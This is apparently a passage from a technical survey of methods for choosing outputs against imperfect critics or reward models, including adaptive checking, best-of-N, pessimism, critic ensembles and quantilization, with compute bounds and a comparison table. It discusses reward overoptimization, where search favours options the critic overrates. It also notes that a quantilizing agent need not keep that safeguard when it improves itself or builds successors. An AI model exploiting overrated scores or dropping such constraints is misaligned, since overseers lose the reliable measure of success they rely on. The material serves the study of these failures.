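The expected compute needed to find a correct answer is then c_check/τ. Suppose a check takes 10 units of compute and generating an answer takes 1. One answer in ten scores high and has a 50 per cent chance of passing, while the others have a 5 per cent chance. The threshold τ is 0.25, so the program checks only the high-scoring answers. On average it generates 20 answers and checks two, using 40 units in total. Checking every answer would take about 116.

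In practice, h is unknown. The paper's algorithm, ADAP, generates answers in growing batches, checks those with the highest scores, and stops at the first one that passes. If a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, ADAP's expected compute is at most 154 times that of the best rule that knows h. This bound is too loose to be useful, but ADAP did much better in experiments. Compared with the smallest possible budgets, chosen with knowledge of the answers, it used about three times as much compute on mathematics problems and four times as much on programming problems.

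The mathematics test used 27 competition problems and the programming test 83. Giving every problem the same number of answers and checks, enough to solve them all, used 2.5 times ADAP's budget in mathematics and 5.1 times in programming. With ADAP's average budget, the best fixed plan solved 74 per cent of the mathematics problems and 88 per cent of the programming problems. The critic saved fewer checks than these ratios suggest, since ADAP still checked 57 per cent of the mathematics answers it generated and 43 per cent of the programs. The mathematics critic was the same Qwen PRM that gave Cinquin and colleagues little benefit in tree search.

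The 27 problems were those, out of 60, that the language model had answered correctly at least once in 512 attempts. ADAP would search forever on a problem that the model cannot solve, so a real system needs a limit on how long it searches and sometimes has to return no answer.

The assumption about scores rules out cases where the highest-scored answers are worse than the rest. In those cases, ADAP would still return only answers that pass, but it would spend its early checks on the overrated ones. Dughmi and colleagues prove that without any assumption about scores, every such method has, on some problems, a cost at least c_check/(4 · c_gen) times the best possible. That is 2.5 times if a check costs ten times as much as generating an answer, and 2,500 times if it costs 10,000 times as much.

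Sriraman and Block point out that most real uses of language models have no direct check. Even when the outcome will eventually be clear, it can come too late to serve as a check. The company in the retention example learns whether a plan kept its customers only after a year, so testing five plans one after another would take five years. It could test several plans at once on separate groups of customers, but a year is still too long to wait if the decision is needed now. A one-month trial would be quicker, but somebody would have to use it to estimate how many customers will stay for a year, and that estimate is again a critic's score. The company can still use the one-year results to improve the next critic.

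### What each method gives up

The table compares programs directly, using the critic that overrates one option in 1,000. Each program searches 3,000 options unless its row gives another number.

| Rule | Average true value |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.9 |
| Highest score among only 100 options | 2.3 |
| Random pick from the top 1% | 2.4 |
| Lower of two critics' scores, unrelated errors | 3.5 |
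| Lower of two critics' scores, identical errors | 0.9 |
| Check the ten highest scores, keep the best | 3.5 |

The best of 3,000 options is worth about 3.5 on average. Quantilization loses about a third of that value but needs neither a second critic nor a check. Using two critics recovers nearly all of it if their errors are unrelated, but none of it if their errors are identical. In real ensembles the errors are partly correlated, and users seldom know how strongly.

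Measurements on language models also show that protection can reduce performance. Huang and colleagues' χ² penalty stops accuracy from falling as N grows, but Yu and colleagues call it too conservative because it penalizes good unusual answers as much as bad ones. According to Sriraman and Block, ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better than the χ² method or needed fewer samples. However, choosing N well, as HedgeTune does, requires known true rewards. Yu and colleagues' own penalty avoided this loss on GSM8K, where it did better with 512 answers than the reward model alone did at its best N. Rohatgi and colleagues' backtracking sampler sacrifices speed instead, because it takes many more steps.

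### Which methods change the goal

A program that checks answers with a test returns only those that pass, however highly the critic scores the others. If passing the test means achieving the goal, as with a valid proof of the right statement, the program stops only when it has succeeded. A set of example inputs is a weaker test for code, because a long enough search can find incorrect code that passes.

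Pessimism makes the search maximize a lower bound on value. This is a step towards the outcome rule, because it treats a score as uncertain evidence. But the lower bound is also fixed during the search, so a longer search will favor options that the critic overrates and the uncertainty estimate fails to mark down. Marking plan B down also gives the program no reason to run the trial that would show whether account managers work.

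A penalty for leaving the prior and quantilization only weaken the optimization pressure on the critic. Both still use the critic's ranking as the only measure of success, so neither protects against an overrated option that is common under the prior. If a language model proposes plans A and B equally often and the critic mistakenly scores B higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always picks B. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizing agent has no particular reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself, or to make other agents it builds quantilize. Quantilization governs how the agent chooses, but nothing in its ranking of outcomes favours a successor that also quantilizes.
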